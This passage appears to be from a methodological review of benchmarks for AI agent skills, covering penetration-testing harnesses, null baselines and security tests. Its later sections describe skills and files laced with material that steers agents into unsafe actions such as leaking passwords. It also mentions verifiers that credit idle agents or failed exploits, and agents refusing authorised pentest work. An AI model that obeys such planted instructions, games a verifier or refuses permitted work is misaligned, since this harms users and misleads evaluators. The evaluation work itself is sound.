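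Adding more skills can make an agent less likely to load the right one. *SkillBrowser* (2026) kept the tasks, model and correct skill fixed and changed only how many skill descriptions the agent could see. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that require theorems, Qwen3.6-Plus loaded the correct skill 71.2% of the time with 4 descriptions and 7.1% with 512.

In a related experiment on SkillsBench, described by Zhang, Song and Wei expanded a set of helpful skills to 202, which lowered the pass rate by 21 percentage points. They attribute about 14 of those points to changes in which skills the agent opened. However, they kept only combinations of tasks and models in which every original skill had appeared to help. If they reused the same runs to measure the drop, regression to the mean would make the drop look larger than it was.

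The skill a search program ranks first may also be relevant without being the most useful. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), the top-ranked skill had a lower pass rate than at least one lower-ranked skill in 16 of 69 comparisons. Some of these cases are probably due to chance, since the top-ranked skill was compared with several others and had to do worse than only one of them to be counted. With Qwen in OpenCode, the top-ranked skills also produced a lower pass rate than no skill. Replacing them with the skills that best supported the operations each task required raised the pass rate from 14.5% to 20.3%, above the no-skill baseline.

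*SkillBuffBench*, by Dong and colleagues, will measure more directly how much having to search for skills lowers performance, using the three conditions described earlier (no skill, hand-picked skills and automatic selection). The plan is to pair each of 11 models with each of four harnesses and run every task six times per condition, three with memory on and three with it off, for 3,168 runs. Dong and colleagues had not published results as of November 2026. The benchmark has only four tasks so far, two in materials science and two in biology, so even thousands of runs will provide little evidence of how far the results extend to other work.

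### What the logs can diagnose

A single log shows whether an agent opened a skill in that run, but the same agent may choose differently next time. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan 20,400 trials to measure how often agents open a relevant skill when the same situation recurs. This inconsistency matters most for work that needs several skills. If an agent independently opens each of four relevant skills 60% of the time, it will open all four in only about 13% of runs (0.6⁴).

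*SKILL-USE* separates opening a skill from following it. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, tested eight models in two harnesses on 177 tasks, each with one relevant skill among 79 real ones. Their score is zero if the agent never opens the skill. Otherwise it is

0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × boundary

Compliance is the weighted share of the skill's required steps that the agent carried out, and boundary is the weighted share of its prohibitions that the agent respected. An agent that opens the skill, completes 60% of the steps and respects 70% of the prohibitions scores 0.63. GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the highest average score, 0.613.

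| Harness and model | Opened the skill | Compliance when opened | Boundary when opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 0.625 | 0.723 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96.6% | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 0.588 | 0.699 |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0% | 0.571 | 0.701 |
| Codex, Qwen3.6-Max | 68.4% | 0.304 | 0.571 |

These results suggest different fixes. DeepSeek in Claude Code usually fails to open the skill, so a developer could start with a clearer description or an instruction to check for skills. Qwen in Codex opens the skill about two thirds of the time but then skips most of the required steps, a problem that a better description would not fix.

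The compliance figures also have a selection problem. DeepSeek's 0.588 comes from the third of runs in which it opened the skill, and those may involve procedures that are easier to follow. The figure doesn't measure how well DeepSeek would follow the skills it didn't open.

A higher opening rate can also mean more unnecessary openings. Han, Xu and colleagues also wrote 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but did not need its procedure. On the tasks where models differed, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which open relevant skills very reliably, made most of the unnecessary openings.

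The *SKILL-USE* score measures how closely an agent follows a skill, but not whether it completes the user's task. To see how the two are related, the researchers took 779 runs in which the agent had opened the skill and paired each with a run that had no skill library. Runs that scored below about 0.5 completed less of the task than the paired runs without a library, and runs that scored higher completed more. The researchers conclude that following a procedure halfway is worse than having no procedure.

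That may be true, but luck could produce the same pattern. A run that goes wrong early often leaves both the skill's steps and the user's task unfinished, even if the skill has no effect. Sorting runs by how well they followed the skill puts many of these unlucky runs in the low group, while the runs paired with them have ordinary luck. A better test would randomly assign agents either the complete skill or a version with some steps removed, then compare the two groups, including every run.

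After using logs to repair a skill, a developer still needs to test whether the skill helps. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), an agent that was not told to use skills opened neither of two skills in 75 episodes of one benchmark. It opened another skill, whose description an optimisation program had rewritten, in 60 of 75. The new description clearly got the agent to open the skill, but finding out whether the skill helped requires comparing all 75 episodes, including the 15 when the agent didn't open it, with a no-skill baseline.

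## Security tasks with and without added skills, prompts or tools

Adding a skill to an existing agent is meant to change only one thing, but a team that builds a new security agent often changes the model, harness, prompt and budget together. The team then compares the new agent with an older system. If the new agent scores higher, any of these changes could be the reason. Dhakal and colleagues call this the attribution problem.

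In penetration testing, someone tries to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Researchers often test agents for this work on "capture the flag" challenges. Each challenge hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or website, and an agent passes by producing the flag. The verifier only has to check one piece of text, so the score is usually reliable, but explaining why an agent got that score is harder.

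*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares two systems on the same set of challenges. D-CIPHER solved 19.0% and EnIGMA 13.5%, and the survey attributes the 5.5 percentage-point lead to D-CIPHER dividing its context among three agents. That explanation may be right, but the two scores aren't enough to establish it. A better test would run D-CIPHER with and without the division, using the same model and budget.

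### A plain coding agent as the baseline

Dhakal and colleagues at Kroda Labs measured how much of the work a general coding agent can do alone. They ran three such agents (Codex, OpenCode and Pi) on XBOW's 104 web-hacking challenges. All three used GPT-5 and could spend at most $0.75 per challenge. The researchers planted a new random flag in each run, so a model could not pass by remembering an old one.

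Codex solved 70 challenges in each of two runs. OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46, at less than half the cost. MAPTA, a specialised system that gives several agents different roles, has a published score of 76.9% with GPT-5. Its lead is 9.6 pp over the average for Codex, 23.5 pp over OpenCode and 26.9 pp over Pi, so the choice of plain agent makes a large difference to such comparisons. Dhakal and colleagues used Codex, the strongest of the three, as their baseline; a weaker one would have made specialised systems look better.

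They then tested whether security instructions would improve Codex. One version had a detailed task prompt and the other a "whole-system" prompt.

| Prompt | Solved in run 1 | Solved in run 2 | Average | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 70 | 70 | 67.3% | $27.71 |
| Detailed task prompt | 64 | 58 | 58.7% | $32.81 |
| Whole-system prompt | 60 | 68 | 61.5% | $32.28 |

The agent solved fewer challenges on average with either security prompt than with the default prompt, and its runs cost about a sixth more. Some of the difference could be luck, since the two identical runs with the default prompt had different outcomes on 22 challenges. With that much variation, chance would typically shift the difference between two such averages by about three challenges. The nine-challenge drop with the detailed prompt is therefore probably real on this benchmark, while the six-challenge drop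 with the other prompt is borderline.

The result covers two prompts, one agent and one model, so it doesn't show that security advice is useless in general. The prompts also differ in both what they said and how the agent received them, so it is unclear what caused the harm. But a team that tested only its own security prompt could easily have assumed it was helping.

### What remains after matching the model

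To estimate what a specialised harness adds, Dhakal and colleagues calculate a residual:

residual = published score of the specialised system − average score of the plain agent with the closest matching model

They apply it to MAPTA and to PentestGPT V2, which adds a structured memory and a method for searching through possible plans.

| System | Model | Published score | Plain Codex, average of two runs | Residual | Plain Codex, solved in either run |
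|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 pp | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 pp | 88.5% |

These leads are some evidence that the specialised harnesses help. If the published systems vary from run to run about as much as Codex does, chance alone would seldom produce a lead of 9.6 pp but could easily produce one of 5.2 pp. Dhakal and colleagues treat a residual of 5 pp or less as little practical difference. One more success in either of Codex's two runs with GPT-5.2 would have brought PentestGPT V2's lead below 5 pp.

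The calculation holds the model constant but little else. Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2, so they compare their own measurements with scores from other laboratories. They had to repair about 40 of the 104 challenges, so the systems did not all face exactly the same benchmark, and the budgets also differed. The residual includes the effects of these differences as well as any effect of the harness.

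MAPTA's lead does not seem to come from higher spending, since it cost $0.206 per challenge and Codex cost $0.266. The cost comparison for PentestGPT V2 is less useful because its $0.18 is a median and the $0.486 for Codex is a mean. A failed attempt by Codex with GPT-5.2 cost $1.43 on average and a successful one $0.25. Since most attempts succeeded, using a median would largely leave out the expensive failures.

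The last column of the table favours the plain agent because it counts a challenge as solved if Codex succeeded in either of two runs. By that measure, Codex beats both specialised systems. But two runs of Codex with GPT-5 cost about $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA's single run, and MAPTA would probably also solve more challenges with a second attempt.

Changing the model appears to have had a larger effect than either harness. Codex averaged 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. Dhakal and colleagues also raised the spending limit per challenge from $0.75 to $1.50 and then $5.00, but this explains little of the gain, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 challenges for no more than $0.75 each. Training data is another possible explanation. The challenges are public, so newer models may have learned how some of them work, even though the flags are random.

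A team that built a new harness around GPT-5.5 and solved 88% of the challenges could report an 11 pp improvement over MAPTA, even though plain Codex solves more with the same model. Codex with GPT-5.5 leaves only eight challenges unsolved in each run, so the benchmark is also becoming too easy to measure improvements at this level.

### Evidence from other harness comparisons

A test on a real network gives stronger support for specialised harnesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a system called ARTEMIS significantly outperformed several other agents. One version of ARTEMIS used the same model as Codex, GPT-5, so a better model can't explain that version's lead over Codex. The other agents tended to lose track of the overall goal and do only superficial work. A network takes longer to explore than a single XBOW website,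 which may be why the harness mattered more here.

Two other differences could account for part of ARTEMIS's lead. It ran up to eight sub-agents at once, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. Some of the other agents, including Claude Code, also refused to do the work, while ARTEMIS did not refuse when it used the same models. A refusal is a failure for someone who has authorised the test, but it is weak evidence of how well the agent could have done the work.

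*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) uses a cleaner design, running several harnesses with the same model, challenges and budget per challenge. It examines whether the harnesses solve different challenges, and concludes that a combination is better than any single harness. But repeating one harness also helps, as the two Codex runs show. A combination therefore has to beat repeated runs of the best single harness with the same total budget.

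*Cochise* (2026) reports that researchers have gradually replaced complex penetration-testing harnesses with simpler ones and more capable models, which is consistent with the strong results of plain Codex. It also describes benefits that a pass rate doesn't measure. For example, a harness can record and block an agent's actions, and running the agent on a separate machine from its targets can prevent it from altering its own logs.

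### Hacking challenges with four amounts of documentation

To test written guidance alone, researchers have to keep the model and tools fixed. *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko et al., 2026) did this with an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a set of security tools. The agent attempted each of 15 challenges three times with each of four amounts of documentation, for 180 runs. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam et al., 2026) reanalysed the same runs as a test of skills.

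| Documentation | Length (tokens) | Runs passed | Pass rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions only | 591 | 35 of 45 | 77.8% | 20.1 min |
| Lessons from earlier work | 12,865 | 37 of 45 | 82.2% | 19.1 min |
| Templates for types of challenge | 17,253 | 38 of 45 | 84.4% | 18.5 min |
| All of the above and guides to using it | 36,001 | 39 of 45 | 86.7% | 17.1 min |

The first row is the no-skill baseline. The agent had the documents in its context from the start of each run, and they were not in the skill format. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the text, but not whether an agent would find and open the right skill.

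The pass rate was 8.9 percentage points higher with all the documentation than with none. The 95% interval runs from −6.8 to +24.6, so the documentation may have lowered the pass rate a little or raised it a great deal. The interval also includes the average lift in SkillsBench, so the results do not show that skills help less with hacking than with other work. Chacko and colleagues say they have not shown that the effect is zero.

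Their interval treats the 45 runs in each condition as independent, although they consist of three runs on each of 15 challenges. An interval calculated from the difference between conditions on each challenge is slightly wider, from about −10 to +28 percentage points.

The total contains little information because the agent solved nine of the 15 challenges in every run under every condition. On the other six, it passed 8 of 18 runs without documentation and 12 of 18 with all of it. Three of those four extra passes came from one challenge, which the agent solved in every run with the full set and in no run under any other condition. Without that challenge, the overall pass rates would be 83.3% without documentation and 85.7% with all of it. On another challenge, passes fell from three without documentation to one with all of it.

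Chacko and colleagues argue that leaving the documentation out is the rational choice even if the 8.9 pp gain is real, because the full set is about 60 times as long. This is unconvincing because they compare document lengths rather than the total cost of the runs, and Xu and Wu found that shortening skills saved no money. The runs with full documentation were also shorter on average, because fewer of them reached the one-hour limit.

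Some of the variation came from tools that sometimes stopped responding and used up a run's remaining time, rather than from documentation. Hugglestone and colleagues did not keep the detailed logs needed to count these cases.

Their agent also won a live competition against student teams, with 215 points to the runner-up's 205. It used the full documentation, and no copy of the agent competed without it. The win is good evidence that the whole system was capable, but it doesn't show whether the documentation helped. The penetration-testing survey lists the system's score as 86.7% without the 77.8% baseline, which makes the score hard to interpret.

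### Feedback from tools as a substitute for skills

Chacko and colleagues propose the feedback-bandwidth hypothesis, which holds that skills add little when an agent gets good feedback from its tools. They consider feedback good if the same action always produces the same response, the response is clearly structured, and it arrives quickly enough for the agent to change course. For example, an agent that enters an invalid port number gets an immediate error and can correct the number. A skill that explained the valid range would have saved only one step.

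They draw three predictions from the hypothesis:

1. In the same field, skills should help more if the tools return raw text instead of structured results.
2. With the same tools, skills should help less on tasks that the verifier checks often and immediately than on tasks with rare or late checks.
3. Skills should do harm when they contradict the feedback, and help when they supply something the feedback cannot, such as a convention of the field.

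The 180 runs do not test the first two predictions, because the agent had the same tools throughout and the researchers did not compare different kinds of feedback. Badhe and colleagues nevertheless write that the study proved the hypothesis, and they say it covered more than 120 tasks, although it covered 15.

Chacko and colleagues concede that a ceiling effect could also explain their result. The agent passed 77.8% of runs without documentation, which left little room for improvement. Results on the six challenges that it did not always solve give this explanation some support. The full documentation raised the pass rate on those from 44.4% to 66.7%, a normalized gain of 40%, compared with an average of 25.5% in SkillsBench. This evidence is weak because it comes from 18 runs per condition and depends heavily on one challenge. Still, the overall gain could be small simply because most of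 the challenges were too easy to show a larger one.

One challenge fits the third prediction. The agent tended to choose an unsuitable method, and its tools did not point it to a better one. It failed all six runs without the templates, passed two of three with the templates alone, and passed one of three with the full set of skills. Chacko and colleagues cite this as a case in which skills made performance worse. That is true only when comparing the full set with the templates alone, and the difference is one run. Both did better than no documentation.

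A direct test would use harder challenges and vary both the documentation and the tools. Some agents would get structured tools and others an ordinary command line with the same programs installed, and each group would work with and without skills. The hypothesis predicts that

lift with the command line − lift with structured tools > 0

Each lift is a difference between two pass rates, so this comparison would take many more runs than measuring one lift. Chacko and colleagues propose a version of this experiment. Hugglestone and colleagues propose varying the tools and the model but not the documentation, so their experiment would not test the hypothesis.

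### Larger gains from security skills

Skills helped much more on the seven cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench, where Li and colleagues report that the average pass rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. This gain of 18.9 percentage points is slightly above the average gain across the whole benchmark, and is evidence against a general claim that skills add little in security work. These agents also had more room to improve because their baseline was lower.

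More than half of the lift comes from an intrusion-detection task, where the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%. Zhang and Long have suggested checking this task for hidden rules, so its gain may partly reflect information missing from the instruction. The other six tasks gained about 8.5 pp on average, close to the gain in the hacking study, though skills lowered the pass rate by 7.4 pp on one that involves detecting stolen data leaving a network. Li and colleagues also note that they have no placebo of matched length.

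A skill can also make an agent safer rather than more capable. 1Password, which makes a password manager, built a test called SCAM to measure whether agents avoid common scams while doing office work. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, describes 30 scenarios with simulated email, web browsing and a password vault. In one, a user asks the agent to forward meeting notes to a colleague. The notes contain database passwords, but nobody tells the agent to look for threats.

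Eight models attempted every scenario three times without help and three times with a 1,200-word security skill. These are the safety scores for five of the models and the average for all eight:

| Model | Without the skill | With the skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.3% | 5.9 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 96.6% | 15.5 pp |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 99.3% | 23.7 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 98.1% | 48.7 pp |
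| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 94.8% | 59.9 pp |
| Average of all eight | 59.1% | 97.0% | 37.9 pp |

Critical failures, such as entering a real password on a fake login page, fell from 287 to 10 across all the runs. (The post's opening summary gives 65 and 2, for six models.) Every model improved by more than its scores varied between runs, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The skill also narrowed the gap between models, but some narrowing was inevitable because the best models had little room to improve.

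The skill probably changed when the models checked for danger more than it changed what they knew. In one baseline run, Opus 4.6 submitted the user's password to a fake site and then correctly explained that the address was suspicious. With the skill, it gave the warning before opening the link.

It is unclear how much of the skill is necessary. These scenarios are hard partly because the agent doesn't know it should be suspicious, and any mention of scams would alert it. A useful placebo would therefore be a single sentence asking the agent to check for scams before acting. If that sentence raised the average to 90%, the skill's detailed rules would account for only a small part of the gain.

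1Password wrote both the scenarios and the skill. The skill does not mention any scenario, but some of its rules fit them closely, such as one that tells the agent to read content before sharing it. Without the skill, every model forwarded the meeting notes in every run. With it, six of the eight caught the passwords in the notes every time. Scenarios written by someone who had not seen the skill would give a better estimate of how well it works on new scams. The post also gives no results for harmless messages, so it is unclear how often the skill makes agents reject legitimate requests.

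The SCAM results fit the feedback hypothesis. A fake login page does not return an error that would make the agent stop, and the scammer has the password by the time anything looks wrong. But the results also fit the ceiling explanation, since the average model started at 59% and had room to improve. The two studies differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

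### A large study without a no-skill baseline

*How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 public security skills on 100 known vulnerabilities in Linux. Claude Code attempted every combination of skill and vulnerability with four models, for a total of 14,800 runs. The researchers told the agent which files to inspect. The agent was fully correct in 11.1% of runs, meaning that it identified the type of vulnerability, the function that contained it and the responsible statement.

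Xue and colleagues conclude that the skills provide "useful but limited guidance". Their results support "limited" but not "useful", because every run included a skill, leaving no score without one for comparison. Scores ranged from 3% to 15.75% across the skills, which is good evidence that the choice of skill matters. But if the agent scored 16% without a skill, even the best one would add nothing, while if it scored 2%, all 37 might help. Running each model once on each vulnerability without a skill would have taken 400 runs and increased the total by less than 3%.

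The second half of the study has the same gap. Xue and colleagues had a program revise the five best skills based on failed runs, then compared the original and revised versions on 100 new vulnerabilities. Testing on new vulnerabilities was a good choice because it prevents the revised skills from benefiting from answers revealed in earlier runs. The share of fully correct runs rose from 6.05% to 11.20%. Scores improved in 15 of the 20 combinations of skill and model, and fell in three.

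The abstract emphasises an improvement of "up to 8×", the largest of the 20 results, in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2 correct answers in 100 to 16. The original skill in that case was unusually bad for the model, which scored 5 to 13 with the other four. Part of the eightfold gain may therefore come from removing bad guidance. A no-skill baseline would show how much of the improvement came from undoing harm and how much was a gain over running the agent without a skill.

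### Checks that reward a skill's own format

Including a no-skill baseline isn't enough if the scoring favours the skill. The *security-review Skill Evaluation Report* (2026), a developer's test of a skill for reviewing code, is a small example. An agent reviewed three pieces of code once with the skill and once without it. The developer scored the reviews against 40 checks in three categories:

| Category | Checks passed with the skill | Checks passed without the skill |
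|---|---|---|
| Structure of the review | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Standard labels and confidence ratings | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Quality of the security analysis | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Total | 40 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

The total rises from 30% to 100%, but only one of the 28 extra passes concerns the quality of the analysis. The other 27 are for things the skill tells the agent to include, such as a named level of review depth and a list of areas it did not cover. Most of the gain comes from how the test was set up, as with the instruction-following scores of Shaposhnikov and colleagues.

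The tables in the developer's document disagree, so the headline figure without the skill is 20 of 40 instead of 12. The conclusion is much the same either way. Of the 20 failed checks in a separate list, 18 were for missing labels or sections, one was for a missing audit and one was for a false alarm.

On the analysis itself, the agent scored 7.7 percentage points higher with the skill. That is a difference of one check, and each piece of code was run only once with the skill and once without, so it could easily be chance. The agent found every core problem without the skill, and it correctly reported no vulnerabilities in the harmless piece of code both with and without it. The developer acknowledges this, describing the skill's added value as "process discipline, not discovery capability".

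The 13 analysis checks may understate how much the skill reduces false alarms. When comparing the reviews, the developer identified three false alarms without the skill, including one rated as high severity, and reported that the skill avoided them. False alarms waste a security team's time, so this benefit is worth testing on more code, with several runs per condition. The people judging the findings should see them in a common format, without knowing which reviews used the skill.

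A company may also need a specific format, such as standard labels for an audit or a summary that another program can read. In that case, the baseline agent should receive a short template that lists the required sections and labels. If it passes the same 27 checks with the template, the company could get the format it needs without loading a skill of about 3,800 tokens.

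## Security tests checked with idle agents, clean inputs and harmless samples

A null baseline can also show whether a test works. The experimenter gives the test something whose correct score is known, such as an agent that does nothing, an input that contains no attack, or a skill known to be harmless. If the score is wrong, the test is flawed and will probably score real agents incorrectly too.

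### Agents that do nothing

In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. The verifier mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these requests and leave the database unchanged.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses (*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 2025). It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks because the verifier could not distinguish a correct refusal from an empty response. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%.

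Subtracting 38 points from every airline score would be wrong, because a working agent can fail these tasks by making the forbidden change. An agent that passes half of the airline tasks may have refused correctly every time and solved only 19% of the rest, or made every forbidden change and solved 81% of the rest. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would distinguish these cases.

The maintainers have fixed only part of this. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, says it has incorporated many user corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release let a language model check extra conditions on 112 retail tasks, though only 40 of them have any. The airline tasks kept their old checks.

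*Veritas* (2026), a study that tests verifiers on runs whose correct result is known, found the same problem in November. In 24 of the roughly 50 airline tasks, the reference solution makes no change to the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. The problem evidently survived the March release, because the study also covers banking tasks, which were new in that release according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Τ bench*.

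A benchmark can be designed so that idle agents don't pass. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that involve several simulated services, such as email and calendars. A do-nothing agent, which gave one uninformative reply and used no tools, passed 0 of 397 tasks. Every reference solution uses at least three different tools, and when a task calls for an answer, a separate verifier checks the agent's final message. Of the six benchmarks that Yang and colleagues assessed, only *MultiVerse* reported a do-nothing baseline.

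Even when an idle agent scores zero on a test, other agents can pass without doing what the test is meant to measure. Some *MultiVerse* tasks test whether an agent asks the user for missing information. Agents passed 248 attempts on these tasks without getting any reply from the user. In 169 of them, the agent picked from a visible list of options and happened to choose the answer the user would have given. An agent that works normally but never asks questions would be a better null baseline for these tasks than one that does nothing.

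Verifiers for hacking tasks can also give credit for attacks that did not work. Zhu and colleagues examined CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, the verifier looked for a trace in a log, which an agent could leave even if the attack failed. This flaw raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. For another type, the researchers suspected a bug because agents passed so consistently in trial runs, and they found an unintended shortcut.

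### Scoring a defence on useful work

A safety test that counts only harm gives a perfect score to an agent that never acts. A defence can get some of the same undeserved credit by making the agent refuse more often or give up sooner.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures both safety and task completion in 155 cases built from 47 SkillsBench tasks. The user's request is always harmless, but the skill or the files around it contain material meant to steer the agent into an unsafe action, such as publishing a password. One program checks whether the agent took the unsafe action, and the original verifier checks whether it completed the task.

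These are the results for five of the nine setups. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Harness and model | Unsafe action | Task completed | Task completed with no unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% | 23.9% |
| Codex, GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% | 16.8% |
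| Codex, MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% | 9.7% |

Codex takes unsafe actions less often with MiniMax-M2.7 than with GPT-5.5, but it also completes fewer than half as many tasks, and only about a third as many safely. An idle agent would score 0% for unsafe actions and, if the task verifiers are sound, 0% for both completion and safe completion.

Jin and colleagues also tested two defences on a sample of 60 cases and compared each with a no-defence arm. The first defence consisted of safety rules written in a skill and an AGENTS.md file. The second consisted of automatic guardrails that block risky commands and scan for secrets and malicious instructions.

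| Defence | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules (Codex, GPT-5.4) | 25 | 18 | 20 | 15 |
| Guardrails (Claude Code, GLM-5.1) | 19 | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The written rules probably reduced unsafe actions, since there were 25, 25 and 29 unsafe runs when the whole sample was run three times without them. But the agent also completed fewer tasks. If it had refused to start a random quarter of the cases, the expected results would be 18.75 unsafe runs and 15 completed tasks, almost exactly what the researchers observed. These totals are therefore no evidence that the rules helped the agent distinguish attacks from legitimate work.

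The number of tasks completed safely would be a better measure. Random refusals would lower it by a quarter, while a defence that stopped only the attacks would leave it unchanged or raise it. Jin and colleagues do not report this number for the defended runs.

Counting how often a defence steps in isn't enough to judge it. The guardrails blocked eight actions in six cases, but four of those cases still ended with the unsafe action, and the total number of unsafe runs did not fall.

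The model provider's own safety filter halted some GPT-5.5 runs, and the benchmark recorded that no attack had succeeded in them. This happened only in attacks on the software that runs the agent's code, a category where GPT-5.5 had 3 unsafe runs in 26 and GPT-5.4 had 8. Some of GPT-5.5's advantage there may come from the halted runs. It still completed 12 of the 26 tasks, as many as GPT-5.4, so the halts probably prevented little useful work.

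### Runs without an attack

An agent may do something unsafe even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose it takes an unsafe action in 20% of runs with an attack and in 12% of runs on the same tasks without one. The attack then accounts for 8 percentage points:

effect of the attack = unsafe rate with the attack − unsafe rate without it = 20% − 12% = 8 pp

The other 12 points could come from the agent's own mistakes or from a verifier that wrongly flags harmless actions as unsafe. A defence that lowers the rate from 20% to 12% may therefore have removed everything the attack added, even though the rate fell by only two fifths.

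SkillSafetyBench includes a clean comparison, but it measures only task completion. Jin and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on the original tasks behind the 60-case sample, with unaltered skills. The agent completed 50.0% of the clean tasks, weighted to match the sample, and 31.7% of the attacked ones. The attacks therefore lowered task completion by about 18 percentage points, although the clean figure comes from single runs of 47 tasks. In 8 of the 19 attacked runs that completed the task, the agent also took the unsafe action.

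The paper does not report how often unsafe actions occurred in the clean runs, so it is unclear how much of the unsafe rate the attacks caused. Another of its experiments suggests they caused most of it in at least some cases. In 20 of the 60 cases, the attack depends on something outside the skill's text, such as a program or a stored memory. When the researchers removed that part, the average number of unsafe runs fell from 11.3 to 1. In the other 40 cases, it fell only from 15 to 14, but the skill's text could still carry the attack, so those runs were not clean.

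*SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does report unsafe actions in clean runs. It studies what happens when a skill changes after installation, for example through an update or a withdrawn permission. Each task has a clean and a challenged version, with the same user request and the same limits on what the agent may do. In the challenged version, a problem with the skills could lead the agent to do something the user never authorised, an outcome the paper calls the attack goal.

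Fourteen models attempted 60 of these tasks in both versions, for 840 runs of each:

| Outcome | Clean | Challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 688 (81.9%) | 651 (77.5%) |
| Attack goal reached | 0 | 139 (16.5%) |
| Task completed without the attack goal | 688 (81.9%) | 548 (65.2%) |

Because no clean run reached the attack goal, the whole 16.5% can be attributed to the challenge. The zero rate on clean runs is also good evidence that the check doesn't flag ordinary work. Task completion fell by only 4.4 percentage points, while safe completion fell by 16.7, so measuring only task completion would have missed most of the damage.

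The clean arm also helps to explain the results of individual models. These are counts out of 60 tasks:

| Model | Completed, clean | Completed, challenged | Attack goal reached | Completed safely, challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60 | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 51 | 18 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59 | 52 | 25 | 33 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 20 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

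GPT-6-Luna was the only one of the 14 models that never reached the attack goal, so a ranking by attack success alone would put it first. But it completed only a third of the tasks even when nothing was wrong, and some of its apparent safety may come from doing so little. Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely reached the attack goal, but the challenge cut its completed tasks from 23 to 8.

The benchmark counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task, and the researchers tested the verifier on sample refusals to confirm this. But the 60 tasks are variations on 12 templates, so they provide less evidence than 60 unrelated tasks would.

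#### Four arms for testing a defence

A full test of a defence needs four arms, one for each combination of attack or no attack and defence or no defence. Zhang and colleagues ran all four for a defence that replaces the installed skill with an approved copy. In each arm, two small Qwen models each attempted 189 cases, for a total of 378 runs.

| Outcome | Without the defence | With the defence |
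|---|---|---|
| Altered skill: useful result | 238 | 267 |
| Altered skill: harm observed | 216 | 0 |
| Altered skill: useful result and no harm | 26 | 267 |
| Unaltered skill: useful result | 303 | 294 |

The drop in harm to zero is impressive but unsurprising, because the defence removes the altered code and assumes a trustworthy copy exists. The last row shows how the defence affected users who were never under attack. Sixteen runs lost their useful result and seven gained one, a net loss of 2.4 percentage points. An exact McNemar test on those counts gives p = 0.09, so the loss could be due to chance.

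Another defence told the agent to check each action against what the user had authorised. In 178 runs, covering 89 tasks with the same two models, the number in which the agent completed the task without reaching the attack goal rose from 120 to 129. The rise came from agents completing more tasks overall, 145 instead of 134. Security did not improve, as the attack goal was reached slightly more often, in 21 runs instead of 19. A combined score is therefore best reported together with the separate figures for task completion and attack success.

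### Harmless samples for skill scanners

A scanner reads a skill before anyone installs it and classifies it as malicious or harmless. Its null baselines are two dummy scanners. One flags nothing, so it never raises a false alarm, and the other flags everything, so it never misses a malicious skill. A test needs both malicious and harmless samples to show that neither dummy works.

In *SkillVetBench*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner in which a language model reads a skill's instructions and code without running them. It caught all 78 malicious skills in the test set and flagged none of the 22 harmless ones. SkillSieve, the best of the other scanners they compared, caught 85% of the malicious ones.

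The size of the sample limits what a perfect score can prove. When all n samples come out right, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

n / (n + 3.84)

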